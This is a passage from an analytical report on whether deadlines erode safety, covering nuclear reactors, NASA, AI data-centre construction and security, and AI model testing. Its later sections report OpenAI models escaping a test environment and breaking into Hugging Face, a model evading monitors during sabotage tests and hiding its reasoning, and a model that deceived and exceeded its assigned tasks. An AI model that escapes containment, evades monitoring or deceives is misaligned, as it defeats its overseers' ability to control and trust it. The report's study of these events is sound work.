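In early February 2026, the department also created an exemption from environmental review, which typically includes a public assessment of what an accident could do. It argued that the reactors' safety features, fuel and small stock of radioactive material would limit any harm. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) reports that companies must still apply for the exemption. The department said it would draw on earlier reviews of similar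 technology.

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, thought the exemption was appropriate for some of the reactors. He doubted that written comments from the public would have changed any decision. Lyman replied that most of the designs had existed only on paper, so nobody had enough experience with them to call them safe.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the July 4 deadline. Officials made the changes to speed up the reactor programme, and one promised in June 2025 that a "streamlined set of requirements" would come soon. But the nuclear industry had complained about the cost of security for years. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved the end of ALARA in January 2026, he cited its economic burden and the scientific evidence. Trump had also ordered the environmental exemption in May 2025. An administration with these views would probably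 have loosened the rules without the deadline, though perhaps more slowly and with more public debate.

The drug deadlines left the FDA less time to apply its standards, whereas officials in the reactor programme changed the standards. So when a data-centre developer meets every rule on time, that may be little evidence of safety if the government relaxed the rules to make the deadline achievable.

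### When one department sets the date and checks safety

Congress set up the NRC in 1975 partly because the Atomic Energy Commission had been responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Allison Macfarlane, another former chairman of the NRC, called that arrangement a very strong conflict of interest. The Reactor Pilot Program brought back part of that arrangement, because the Department of Energy chose the companies, promised the president a result and decided whether each reactor was safe to start. The department is also offering land for AI data centres.

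At a meeting with the companies in June 2025, Seth Cohen, a lawyer in the department, said its job was to make sure the government was "no longer a barrier". He promised that the officials overseeing safety would do whatever was needed so that the government did not stop the reactors from reaching criticality by July 4.

The drug deadline leaves the FDA free to reject a drug, but only approved reactors counted toward the Department of Energy's target. The order said the department "shall approve" at least three, so a reviewer who found a serious problem late in the process would have put a presidential promise at risk.

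Each company also had a "Concierge Team" to help move its application along. The members came from the secretary's office and the department's legal and nuclear energy offices, and all reported directly to the secretary. Brumfiel points out that senior officials could use this arrangement to press lower-level staff to speed up safety evaluations, but he does not describe a case in which they did.

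The start-up Oklo shows why such links worry people. In 2022, the NRC rejected its application for a reactor because of significant gaps in its information about possible accidents. The Department of Energy later accepted three Oklo reactors into the pilot programme, including a test version of the rejected design. Wright had sat on Oklo's board until he became energy secretary. Oklo said it had won its places in an open competition, had continued its safety analysis throughout and would still seek an NRC licence. None of its reactors was among those that started by July 4.

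The department was also short of staff. About 30 of its experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed the designs, and in November 2025 the department asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the work.

The reviewers did, however, read documents, interview staff on site and watch them demonstrate their work, according to the Department of Energy's *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026). They found problems, some of which the companies had to fix before startup, and checked how the companies dealt with them. The account does not specify what the problems were or whether any of them delayed a start, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers would have held up a reactor on July 3.

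A rushed review could also affect reactors built long after the deadline. The NRC has agreed to create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy has approved and tested. The NRC told NPR that it will "build on that work, not repeat it" if the department's safety analysis is sound. Macfarlane objected that the NRC needs its own analysis, because companies may build dozens or hundreds of copies of these reactors.

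### Four reactors in thirty days

Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline, all of them in the last 30 days.

| Reactor | Company | Date in 2026 | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares | June 4 | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 18 | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | July 4 | Reactor Pilot Program |

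Unity came through a newer scheme called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, according to tEDmag (2026), a trade magazine that carried the department's announcement. The pilot programme alone therefore did not reach three reactors until the morning of the deadline. This cluster resembles the bunching of gas wells before a lease expires, but four reactors are too few to measure such an effect.

The deadline almost certainly sped up the work. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Taylor said in Bloomberg's *US Nuclear Pilot Program Notches Second Reactor Breakthrough* (2026) that Valar's site was empty nine months before its reactor started. But the companies also had billions of dollars from investors and were racing one another. Valar had already produced a chain reaction in November 2025, in an experiment at Los Alamos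 National Laboratory outside the pilot programme.

Most companies in the programme missed the date. One of them, Radiant, said in June that it would probably start its reactor later in the summer. A single company could wait, but the department needed three successes across the programme. The pressure may therefore have been greater on the regulator than on any one company.

Reaching criticality is also a modest achievement. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, with each atom that splits causing, on average, one more to split. This can happen with so few atoms splitting that the reactor produces almost no heat, which engineers call zero power. A test at zero power shows that the fuel is arranged correctly and the calculations were right, but not that the cooling works, the materials can survive months of heat and radiation, or the plant can make electricity.

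Supporters accept this. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the energy policy group ClearPath, note that scientists first achieved zero-power criticality with a pile of bricks in 1942. They argue that the real value lies in the data and experience, and that companies can now test a design before they commit to a commercial plant. Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, identifies the machine that Aalo started as its Critical Test Reactor, a separate machine that tests the core of a planned 10-megawatt reactor. By the end of June, only Valar's reactor had gone much further, producing tens of kilowatts of heat, according to NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026).

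Four safe starts are also weak evidence that the shorter rules would be good enough for a reactor at full power. A core that has barely run contains little radioactive waste that could leak and gives off little leftover heat that could melt the fuel. A mistake could still cause a sudden surge of radiation and injure people nearby, but a disaster is very unlikely.

Neither the Department of Energy's account of July 14 nor ClearPath's of July 16 mentions an accident at any of the four sites. But both organisations wanted the programme to succeed, and two weeks is a short time to judge a reactor. The Launch Pad is the department's longer-term successor to the pilot programme, so companies will continue to test reactors, but without the July 4 deadline. If the department publishes its reviewers' findings, researchers will be able to compare the reactors that started in the rush to meet that deadline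 with later ones.

### NASA's space-station date

After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, investigators examined how a public date had affected safety managers. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report devoted part of a chapter to NASA's deadline of February 19, 2004, for launching a key section of the International Space Station. NASA had promised to meet that date after large cost overruns damaged its credibility with the White House and Congress. Headquarters gave managers a screensaver that counted down the days. *Columbia* was on a science mission and was not going to the station, but a long delay to its flight would have disrupted the station launches planned after it.

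Foam had also struck part of a shuttle during a launch in October 2002. Managers chose not to classify the strike as an anomaly, a label that would have put more pressure on them to resolve the problem before the next flights. The board concluded that the schedule may have begun to influence such decisions. It did not treat the schedule as the main cause, since shuttles had been losing foam for two decades and NASA had gradually come to accept it. The bank in Oliva and Sterman's model came to accept shorter meetings with customers in much the same way.

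The board recommended that NASA managers regularly review deadlines, rather than give them up, to make sure they understood and accepted any extra risk. It also recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements, decide on any exceptions, and have no responsibility for the schedule or the programme's costs.

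## Safety and security at AI data-centre sites built fast

Companies built the biggest AI data centres of 2025 and 2026 very quickly, mostly on private land. None of the sites below has a known government deadline, although local tax agreements sometimes contain building conditions that reporters miss. Accidents and disputes at these sites can therefore help show whether building quickly for commercial reasons makes sites less safe, but not whether a government deadline would increase the risk.

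### Injuries at Abilene

The best-documented site, in Abilene, Texas, is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion AI building programme. The developer Crusoe started work there in 2024, before Oracle and OpenAI announced their involvement. In January 2025, President Trump presented the programme at the White House and said, "We have to get this stuff built." The companies said they were hurrying to beat China. The project had political encouragement to move fast, but nobody announced a penalty for being late.

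For TIME magazine, Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, examined inspection files, lawsuits and emergency-call records and interviewed three workers. Three people broke their legs in separate accidents in 2025:

- On May 23, a small excavator pinned a worker who was helping to guide it, breaking both his thighbones, his pelvis and an ankle. The safety agency OSHA fined DPR Construction $5,674 for poor training on the dangers of reversing. DPR blamed the worker, and OSHA withdrew the fine in a settlement.
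- A week later, three glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds in total fell on a worker's leg. The subcontractor told OSHA that its employees "were in a rush to complete the project". OSHA accepted its promise of better training and closed the case.
- On July 28, a jack slipped while a crew was raising a pipe, and hit a man on a ladder, who fell. OSHA found that the equipment was unsafe and not designed for the job. It fined the subcontractor $21,000, then cut the fine to $13,000.

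Only the subcontractor in the glass accident mentioned haste. Poor training and makeshift equipment may also result from haste, but they are common on badly run sites where nobody is rushing. The fines were far too small to affect anyone's schedule, since IREN expects to earn $13,000 from its Microsoft contract in less than four minutes.

The workers Chow interviewed described stronger pressure. One electrician said he worked 60-hour weeks in summer heat of 110 degrees Fahrenheit, and blamed the race to catch up with Google. The pooled research on working hours suggests that weeks that long probably make accidents more likely. At a second Stargate site in Abilene, a delivery driver said that in March 2026 a worker on a ladder threw down a chain that hit him on the head. He said the crew was rushed and short-staffed and had no radios. He is suing two contractors, so he has a stake in that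 account, but he also said the site later added staff and radios.

Oracle disputes this account. Souders (2026), in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, writes that the site has had no work-related deaths in nearly 20 million hours of work and a recordable injury rate about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark. Oracle refused to give Chow the data behind that injury figure.

The absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety. Twenty million hours is about 10,000 years of full-time work. The American construction industry had 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, according to BriefGlance's *OSHA Alliance Elevates Construction Safety Week's Mission to Cut Fatalities* (2026). At that rate, the expected number of deaths at Abilene would be 0.92, and an ordinary site with the same hours would have about a 40 percent chance of having none. The count also depends on how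 deaths are classified. In October 2025, a 61-year-old worker was found dead in a portable toilet at the site. Police suspected a medical cause and were still waiting for the autopsy in May 2026. DPR said the death was unrelated to working conditions, and OSHA told Chow that it did not know about the death.

Oracle's injury rate is better evidence, if it is correct. Site managers keep the injury logs themselves, and Chow cites a 2004 study estimating that such logs miss between 33 and 69 percent of injuries and illnesses. But the industry benchmark comes from the same kind of log. If the average employer misses 33 percent of its injuries, Abilene's managers would have to miss about 73 percent of theirs for the site to be as dangerous as the average site. That seems unlikely, so Abilene may well have been safer than a typical building site. A comparison with other very large sites would be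 fairer, because big contractors tend to have fewer serious injuries than small ones, as they did at Denver's airport.

Even a good injury rate implies many more injuries than the public hears about. If the benchmark is around two recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, Oracle's figure implies about 80 at Abilene. Chow found three OSHA investigations and 14 emergency calls, some for illnesses such as heatstroke.

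### What nobody counts

A truck struck and killed a 28-year-old worker at another data-centre site, in Medina County, Texas, and the builders halted work for an investigation, according to BHHC Safety Center's *Tech & Data-Centers*. No public account links his death to the schedule. Transport incidents are the leading cause of death at work in the United States generally, and accounted for 36.8 percent of work deaths in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

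A list of such deaths cannot show whether AI sites are more dangerous than other construction sites, because nobody publishes how many people build them or how many hours they work. Official statistics do not separate data centres from other construction, such as offices and warehouses. Construction Owners' *Construction Deaths Fall in 2024* (2026) reports 1,034 deaths across American construction that year, 41 fewer than the year before.

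Secrecy makes the problem worse. Many workers at Abilene had signed non-disclosure agreements, which companies say they need to protect trade secrets. McNamara and Daalder (2026) report in *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* that unions in seven European countries had difficulty getting into some sites. Builders often have to keep the technology company's name secret too. Some secrecy helps protect computers and model weights, but publishing injury counts would not weaken that protection.

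Injury logs also leave out most harm to people who live nearby. Governing reported that thousands of trucks a day were passing an elementary school in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, on their way to Meta's Hyperion data centre. Officials closed the playground facing the road. If one of those trucks hit a child, the accident would not appear in the builder's injury rate.

Engineering News-Record's *Data Center Building Boom Brings New Spotlight to Safety* quotes Marc Hutson of the builder JE Dunn, who has noticed "an increase in tempo" but says his firm has not sacrificed safety. The article also describes labour shortages and high turnover. At Denver's airport, serious injuries were most common in the first months of a contract, so turnover may be more dangerous than pace.

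### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, saved time by generating its own electricity before it had air-pollution permits. It says it built its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. A grid connection for a site that size usually takes much longer, so xAI brought in turbines that burn natural gas.

Dozens of these turbines had no Clean Air Act permits at first, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*. xAI argued that it needed permits only for turbines that stayed for more than a year, and local health officials agreed. The county later issued a permit, and its air-pollution board voted 6–1 in December 2025 to uphold it.

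xAI used the approach again on a larger scale at Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. The civil-rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, summarises its complaint, which accuses xAI of installing turbines without permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27, able to generate at least 495 megawatts.

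| Date | Who acted | Decision or request |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's environmental regulator | Told xAI that the turbines were exempt, because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months |
| January 15, 2026 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Stated that it has historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources |
| March 10, 2026 | Mississippi's regulator | Issued a permit for 41 turbines |
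| June 15, 2026 | US Justice Department | Asked the court to let it join the case and end it |
| October 19, 2026 | Federal court in Mississippi | Let the department join, but refused to let it end the case |
| October 30, 2026 | Federal court in Mississippi | Ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the case continue |

None of these rulings decides whether xAI broke the law. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) notes that liability was still open after the first October ruling, and the second only rejected xAI's reasons for dismissing the case. xAI has asked an appeals court to pause the lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

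xAI's best defence is that it relied on the regulator's answer. Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but said the court did not have to follow it. The trailers made the exemption look odd from the start. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Federal policy has been mixed. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) weakened the argument that a turbine on a trailer is mobile. It also loosened some limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and created a conditional exclusion for temporary turbines. The law firm Clark Hill notes that the agency could still reclassify trailer-mounted turbines as mobile in a later rule, which would exempt them from the permits at issue here.

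The permit requires a company to show, before it builds, that it will use good pollution controls. Without those controls, the Southaven plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The nearest homes are half a mile away. Earthjustice represents the NAACP. Its figures cover potential emissions, so they don't show how much pollution neighbours breathed or whether anyone became ill.

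The lawsuit has not slowed xAI much. Gizmodo relays reports that xAI added 19 turbines between late March and early May 2026, bringing the total to 46. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put the number at 57 in June.

The possible fines help explain why. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. At the rate in IREN's contract with Microsoft, 495 megawatts of computing would bring in about $13 million a day. This comparison is rough because some of the power runs cooling equipment and xAI's business is different, but it suggests that a company could pay the full fine and still gain by not waiting. An order to switch off the turbines would be a much greater threat, and Earthjustice (2026)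 asked the court for one in May.

In its request, Earthjustice blamed a "move fast and break things" business model. Earthjustice is an advocate, but commercial haste is the most plausible explanation for installing turbines before getting permits. The federal government became involved later, when the Justice Department backed its own request with a declaration from the Pentagon. Once a site is running and the military uses what it produces, the government has a reason to keep it open even if the developer skipped a required step. A public deadline would give officials another reason to keep it open.

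### What commissioning tests find

Commissioning means testing a building's equipment before anyone relies on it. Engineers test the large machines at the factory, check them again after installation and start each one separately. Then they run all the systems together and deliberately switch some equipment off. This last test needs nearly everything else to be complete, so it has the least time left when a project runs late.

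To test the power supply, technicians connect large electric heaters that draw as much electricity as the computers will. They then cut the grid supply and check whether the batteries take over at once and the generators start before the batteries run down. The test can reveal faults that cause no trouble on an ordinary day, such as a switch wired to the wrong supply or a circuit breaker that trips when the generators take the load. AI training puts extra strain on the equipment because thousands of chips can pause and restart together, making the site's power use jump within seconds. Heaters running at a steady level don't reproduce those jumps.

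Most new AI chips need liquid cooling. Before the chips arrive, crews pressure-test the pipes for leaks and flush out metal shavings that could block the narrow channels carrying liquid past each chip. They also stop a pump while the system is at full heat to check that the backup starts in time. Densely packed computers can overheat very quickly without coolant, so a backup pump that starts a minute late may be useless.

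Battery fires are harder to test for. A faulty lithium-ion cell can heat itself, ignite its neighbours and give off flammable gas. Technicians simulate a gas leak or a high temperature instead of starting a real fire in a new battery room, then check that the fans start, the batteries disconnect and the alarm reaches the fire service. In September 2025, a fire that started while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at a South Korean government data centre took hundreds of public services offline. The centre was already operating, so the fire shows how disruptive a battery fire can be, but not how rushed construction affects the risk.

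Shortening a test, like skipping it, can leave faults undetected. Suppose a badly tightened electrical joint fails after an average of 100 hours at full load, with the same chance of failure in every hour. A 72-hour test would find the fault 51 percent of the time, and a 24-hour test only 21 percent. Builders also need to leave time for repairs and another test, because a thorough test in the last two days before opening may find a fault too late to fix it.

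Spare equipment can hide skipped or failed tests for years. If a data hall has six pumps and needs five, it will run normally with one broken pump until a second fails. The operator may then blame the second pump and never learn that the first had failed its test or had never been tested.

Operators have strong reasons to test power and cooling, because an outage stops their revenue and can ruin a training run. They have weaker reasons to test fire protection, because a fire is much less likely than an outage and an insurer may pay for much of the damage. Local fire officials can normally refuse to let a building open, which helps if they have enough time and know enough about large battery rooms.

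### A rushed test in Belgium

Testing can itself be dangerous if rushed. Many developers open a large site in stages, so technicians switch on one hall while builders are still working in the next. A cable that was dead in the morning may be live by the afternoon. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safe Handoffs* (2026) advises managers to check people's qualifications and to make someone responsible for announcing each change.

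McNamara and Daalder report that a 34-year-old electrical tester was injured in an explosion at Google's data centre in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium, in March 2026. He had worked almost ten hours when his manager asked for two more quick tests. His protective suit was in a locked equipment room, and fetching it would have added 15 minutes. People were waiting, so he went without it. He said the managers had confirmed that the power was off. The first test went well, but the cables were live during the second, and the explosion burned 12 percent of his body. Doctors kept him in a coma for five days.

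He said he felt unable to refuse because he had a week-by-week contract and people at the site had been fired for saying no. Through this kind of pressure, a deadline can affect workers who have never heard of it, as with the tower climbers. The pressure he described came from his supervisors, not from any government deadline.

Belgium's labour inspectors closed the case in October and found no wrongdoing, although the tester said they had never interviewed him. Hospital records and a colleague's account confirm the injury but not everything he said about the pressure. Even if his whole account is true, more time for the project might not have prevented the accident. A rule that testers must always check for themselves that a cable is dead would have protected him more directly, if the managers had enforced it.

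### What guarding model weights requires

A thief can copy model weights without removing anything from the building, and the owner may never notice. RAND, an American research institute, published a widely used scale in 2024 for how well a company protects its weights. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
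- SL3: organised cybercriminals and dishonest employees.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: those agencies' highest-priority operations.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff, tampering with hardware and breaking into the software that runs the model. A single weak point may be enough for a theft, so a fence and guards add little protection if the network is badly designed.

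The building has to keep strangers away from the computers. The owner also needs to know who made and handled the equipment, because a chip or network switch that has been tampered with could send data out. People with access need background checks, and none of them should be able to copy the model weights while acting alone. The network should have as few routes as possible for data to leave the site.

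Design can help, for example by limiting the speed of outgoing traffic. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. At 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than nine days, giving guards much longer to notice. The text of a model's answers is small, so a computer hall can still serve many customers through a slow connection. The limit is harder to apply to training across several sites, which needs much more traffic.

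Some of these measures have to be in the design from the start, while others can wait until shortly before the weights arrive.

| Measure | When the developer must decide | If the decision comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rooms, secure cable routes, shielding against stray radio signals | Before the building design is final | Builders have to alter a building full of running computers |
| Chips that keep weights encrypted during use | When ordering chips | The owner has to replace the chips or do without |
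| Checks on suppliers and deliveries | Before the first order | Inspectors have to examine installed equipment, and may miss tampering |
| Isolated network with limited outgoing traffic | During network design | Technicians can add it, but with rewiring and downtime |
| Background checks on staff | Months before people start work | New staff wait outside, or managers let them in unchecked |
| Access rules, monitoring and alarms | Before the weights arrive | Fairly easy to add or improve |

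### How long the higher levels take

When RAND published its scale, it thought that no AI company could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary measures, such as special hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights, could take about five years to develop. The SL5 Task Force has since begun to design for that level, especially the parts that take longest.

Biden's revoked order set out 30 months between selection and full capacity, which is too short for five years of hardware development, whatever the lease required. A developer could install such hardware at opening only if someone else had started work on it years earlier. Most measures for the lower levels could be completed in that time, provided the developer knew which level it was aiming for when it drew up the plans.

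The order's deadline for starting construction was therefore a bigger threat to the building's security than its deadline for reaching full capacity. If the government had not settled its security standards in the six months before construction was due to start, the developer would have had to guess at them or start a building that might not meet them. The full-capacity deadline would mainly have put pressure on later work, such as background checks and tests in which authorised hackers try to break in.

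Opening in stages also creates a security problem. About 8,000 people have worked at the first Abilene campus, employed by a long chain of contractors. If one hall holds valuable model weights while thousands of builders still have access to the site, the site's fence offers little protection. The hall then needs its own walls, guards and entrance, and a hurried developer might put these off until the builders have left.

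A late security programme does not have to delay the opening. The operator could run the site at full load on less sensitive work, such as models whose weights are already public, and bring in secret weights once the checks are complete. This would meet a full-capacity deadline measured by electricity use. But a company that paid for a frontier data centre usually wants its best model there as soon as possible, so the temptation to bring in secret weights before the checks are complete would come more from its own business plan than from the lease.

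### Has anyone put off security to meet a date?

There is no documented case of an AI data centre putting off or waiving security work to meet a government deadline. The nearest example is the experimental reactor programme, where officials cut back the security rules ahead of the July 4 target.

In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic loosened the security standard that would apply to the model. The new version no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already have access to the systems that handle the weights. The timing suggests that the launch may have influenced the change, but Anthropic could also have decided that the old standard was unrealistic. Anthropic chose the launch date itself, and no building or public contract depended on it.

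The lack of known cases at data centres is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders can't tell when a background check has been skipped, and a company that found out would rarely announce it.

### Why operators may protect their sites anyway

Large operators have a lot to lose from poor security. The chips at a single site can cost billions of dollars, as IREN's do, and the weights of a leading model can be worth more than the building that houses them. A thief who copied the weights would gain years of research without paying for it. AI companies can also choose between data centres, so a site developer with a reputation for leaks could lose its best customers. On this view, a company would protect its weights even if it faced a public deadline and no lease required it to.

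This argument is strong for guards, locks and cameras, because the operator pays for stolen or damaged chips and can count them to find out what is missing. It is weaker for model weights. If a foreign government stole them and used them for cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, most of the loss would fall on other people. The site developer also doesn't own the weights, and if its contract limits what it owes after a theft, it may gain more from opening on time than from another month of checks. An AI company can correct this by inspecting the site and withholding its weights until the work is complete, but by then it may have promised its own customers a launch date.

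## Whether building deadlines shorten the testing of AI models

A launch date promised to customers can also cut into the time for testing the model itself. Before release, an AI company checks whether the model could help someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, whether it deceives people, and whether users can get around its safeguards. Much of this testing needs a nearly finished model, so it comes late in the schedule, like the commissioning of a data centre.

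A government's building deadline can affect the testing of AI models only indirectly. The deadline has to change the site's opening date, the new date has to change the AI company's plans for training and release, and those plans have to leave less time for testing.

### From opening day to release date

The argument that building deadlines shorten testing starts with the cost of the computers. At the rate in IREN's contract with Microsoft, a one-gigawatt site would cost its customer about $27 million a day. An AI company paying that much has good reason to decide months ahead which model it will train there and when the model will start to earn money. It may then give customers a launch date, or investors a revenue forecast, that depends on that plan.

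Suppose the plan allows 16 weeks for training and six for testing, with a release 22 weeks after the site is due to open. If the site opens four weeks late and the company keeps its release date, only two weeks remain for testing. Moving the release back would preserve all six weeks, but managers may decide that they can't afford to wait, because four weeks of computing is worth about $750 million.

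This reasoning is partly mistaken, because the company owes the $750 million whether or not it releases the model. Waiting costs it only the extra income the new model would have brought in, which may be much less. But a company with loan payments due may need that income quickly.

A building deadline could also help testers in this example. If a rival's plans determine the release date and a government deadline gets the site open a month sooner, testers could have an extra month. The risk of shortened testing is greater when a developer wins public land by promising an optimistic date, the AI company plans a launch around that date, and the site then opens late.

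### Other uses for a new site

The argument against a link between building deadlines and shorter testing is that none of the American orders and bid requests sets a release date for a model. Even a full-capacity target requires only that the computers run, and they can run something other than the newest model.

AI companies have had plenty of work for their computers besides running their next model. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its capacity. A company in that position could use a new site to serve existing models while it finished testing the next one.

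Filling a new site with paying customers would be harder if demand fell, which is also when a government deadline adds the most pressure. So the deadline is most likely to affect model testing when a company has to open a site it can't fill and hopes that a new model will attract customers.

Safety work can also use some of the new capacity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that automated monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. If power use rises in proportion, monitoring 100 megawatts of activity takes another 20 megawatts. A company that is short of computers may therefore be tempted to monitor less, and a new site would ease that pressure. But more computers can't speed up all safety work, because people still have to work out what caused a strange result and check that the repair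 worked.

### Shortened tests in 2024 and 2025

The best-known reports of rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date that its own leaders had set.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one of them called the change "reckless".

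The Financial Times' eight sources described less thorough testing and fewer resources as well as shorter tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). A shorter test alone isn't necessarily worse, since software can now do some of the work. The press accounts attribute the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and don't mention a building or a government contract.

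OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company's leaders to put a launch date ahead of the safety group's advice. This internal group recommended safeguards for powerful models, and the leaders could approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversaw these decisions.

OpenAI also chose to postpone a model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* explains that other companies could download this model and run it on their own computers. OpenAI could not have recalled the model after a mistake, which may be why it was more patient.

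### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. OpenAI describes a narrower pause, saying it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays".

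Around the same time, OpenAI was testing Astra. On August 7, it said it would expand its tests and could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days later.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the critical level. By then OpenAI had isolated the model more strictly, added monitoring and barred staff from using it until it passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In the tests, Astra behaved better than the previous model but was also better at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning. When testers told it to attempt certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. Outsiders can't easily judge whether another month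 of testing would have led to a different decision.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep the delay short. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a week after OpenAI announced the extra tests, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify that a model is safe.

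The clearest case of testing taking priority over a launch came later in September, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

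On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is good evidence that a planned launch and strong competition don't always override test results. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case is also weak evidence of how long OpenAI tests its models, because a company may cancel a launch over an obvious problem and still allow too little time to find a subtle one.

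*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. But employees at both companies told Mills they feared their executives would choose profits over safety.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised afterwards not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. President Trump had called proposals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. His statement is a form of government pressure, but it involves no date or contract. A government can also slow releases. Axios notes that OpenAI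 and Anthropic have to go through a voluntary federal review, whose details are not public.

### Testing before a model is released

A tight schedule could cause harm even if the company never moves a release date, because staff often use a new model before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that Astra had to pass the alignment evaluation before OpenAI used it more widely inside the company. This is close to a hold point, where work stops until someone independent has checked it. But OpenAI was checking its own model, so executives in a hurry could have more influence over the result than they would over an independent check.

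OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it. Under such a rule, an expensive new site could be ready to train a model while staff were still gathering the safety evidence. The opening date would then put pressure on the decision to start training, months before anyone set a release date.

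### Normalization of deviance

The evidence so far concerns decisions that somebody knew were about safety. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. They take the idea of normalization of deviance from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing seven astronauts. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the practice as normal.

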